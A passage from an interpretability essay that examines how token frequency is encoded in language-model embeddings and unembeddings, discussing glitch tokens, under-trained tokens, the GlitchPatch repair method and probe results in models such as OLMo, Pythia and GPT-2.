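In tied models such as Gemma and GPT-2, the push at the output layer also changes the vector the model reads when an unseen token appears in a prompt. A large component of that vector serves to prevent the token's prediction. Some of the odd behaviour of glitch tokens in GPT-2 may come from this component rather than from a lack of content, though it is hard to distinguish the two causes using the model's outputs.

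Miyashita also used the unembedding matrix to search for glitch tokens without running the model. A score calculated from GPT-OSS-120B's singular directions identified a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch token. This is encouraging, but a single known token is a small test compared with the OLMo vocabulary.

### Failing a test is different from being rare

Glitch tokens are still common in current models, by some definitions. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also tested ten open models on every token in their vocabularies, asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Glitch tokens made up 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's, and an average of 14.88% across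 the ten models.

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. For Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of tokens as Llama 3.1, they confirmed 556 tokens, or 0.4%. Tang and colleagues' figure for Llama 3.1 is about forty times higher, probably because their tests are much broader. A model can be well trained on a word and still miscount its letters, because it receives the word as one vector and not as a string of characters. Most of the tokens that Tang and colleagues identified may therefore be ordinary, so their rates aren't a reliable measure of the share of the vocabulary at the rare end of the frequency direction.

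Their repair method is more relevant to the objection. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text. For example, when the model received "fortawesome", the name behind an icon library, as a single token, it described a game about building forts. After the replacement, it gave a relevant answer. On average, the method fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens.

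So the model often has the relevant knowledge about the string but can't retrieve it from the single token's vector, as we would expect if the vector lacks features that training would normally add. This is only partial support, because splitting a token into shorter pieces also makes spelling and counting easier when the token is well trained. In a tied model, replacing the token also avoids any harmful component that the output layer added to its vector.

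The choice of pieces also matters. When Tang and colleagues undid the last merge for every glitch token, they fixed only 37% of them in Llama and 41% in Qwen. Many normal tokens then stopped working, because the tokenizer needed the deleted merges to build them. For instance, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure".

### Most of the vocabulary is neither rare nor unseen

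All of this concerns the rarest tokens, and there are very few of them. Suppose 0.4% of the tokens, about the share confirmed in OLMo, have counts 100,000 times lower than the rest on average, and the log₁₀ counts of the rest have a standard deviation of 1. A direction that only separates these tokens from the others would have an R² of about 0.09. If they made up 1% of the tokens, it would be about 0.20. Osier's probes typically reached 0.81, so most of that has to come from differences among tokens that the model has seen many times.

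Missing gradients can't explain those differences either. Suppose a model trains on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which is roughly OLMo's scale. A token with 2 million occurrences appears four times per batch on average and is missing from only about 2% of batches. If frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the 50,000th most common token would occur about 3.5 million times. Real frequencies fall faster among the rarest tokens, but a large part of the vocabulary still gets an input gradient at almost every step. The correlation in OLMo continues among these tokens, up to counts thousands of times higher than 2 million.

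The gradient at the output layer explains these differences for unembeddings. A token with a million occurrences and one with a billion both get enough training to settle where the model's average probability for the token matches its frequency.

A token that never occurs has no such point. Its ideal logit is minus infinity, and its vector keeps moving until its gradient becomes negligible. How far it moves depends on the length of training and the optimizer, so its final position doesn't measure frequency. Adding one to every count, as Osier did, gives these tokens a log count of zero, but training need not place them where a line fitted to the other tokens would put a count of zero. A frequency probe should therefore be least reliable for the rarest tokens. *GPT2 is unigram-ist* may have found errors of this kind in GPT-2.

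The objection also doesn't fit well with the timing, because frequency was readable in Pythia's unembeddings very early in training. If the direction were what remains after all the other features have been learned, one would expect it to become clear only once the model had learned many of them.

The objection is harder to dismiss for separate embeddings in the middle of the range. No softmax forces these vectors to encode frequency, and the idea that common tokens have more features fits the available results fairly well. It predicts longer vectors for common tokens, as in OLMo v1.7 and the model of Jaiswal and colleagues. It could also explain why a probe can recover frequency from Pythia's embeddings, if many features are either present or absent.

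But it's not obvious that common tokens have more features. "hedgehog" is an animal, a noun, a mammal and a video game character, while "the" has hardly any meaning. For "the" to have more features, it would need many for grammar and for the contexts in which it appears. The number of features might also level off among tokens with millions of occurrences, since the model has had enough examples to learn what each one means. But the length of OLMo's embeddings evidently keeps tracking frequency well beyond that point.

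Length is a weak test here because a token's existing features could become stronger with frequency without any new ones appearing. Similarity would be a better test. If common tokens have more features from a shared pool, two well-trained common tokens should on average be more similar than two well-trained rarer ones, even when all four are nouns of the same length. If the two pairs were about equally similar and the common pair was only further along one direction, that direction would look more like a feature for frequency itself, or for something closely related, such as how common the next token is likely to be.
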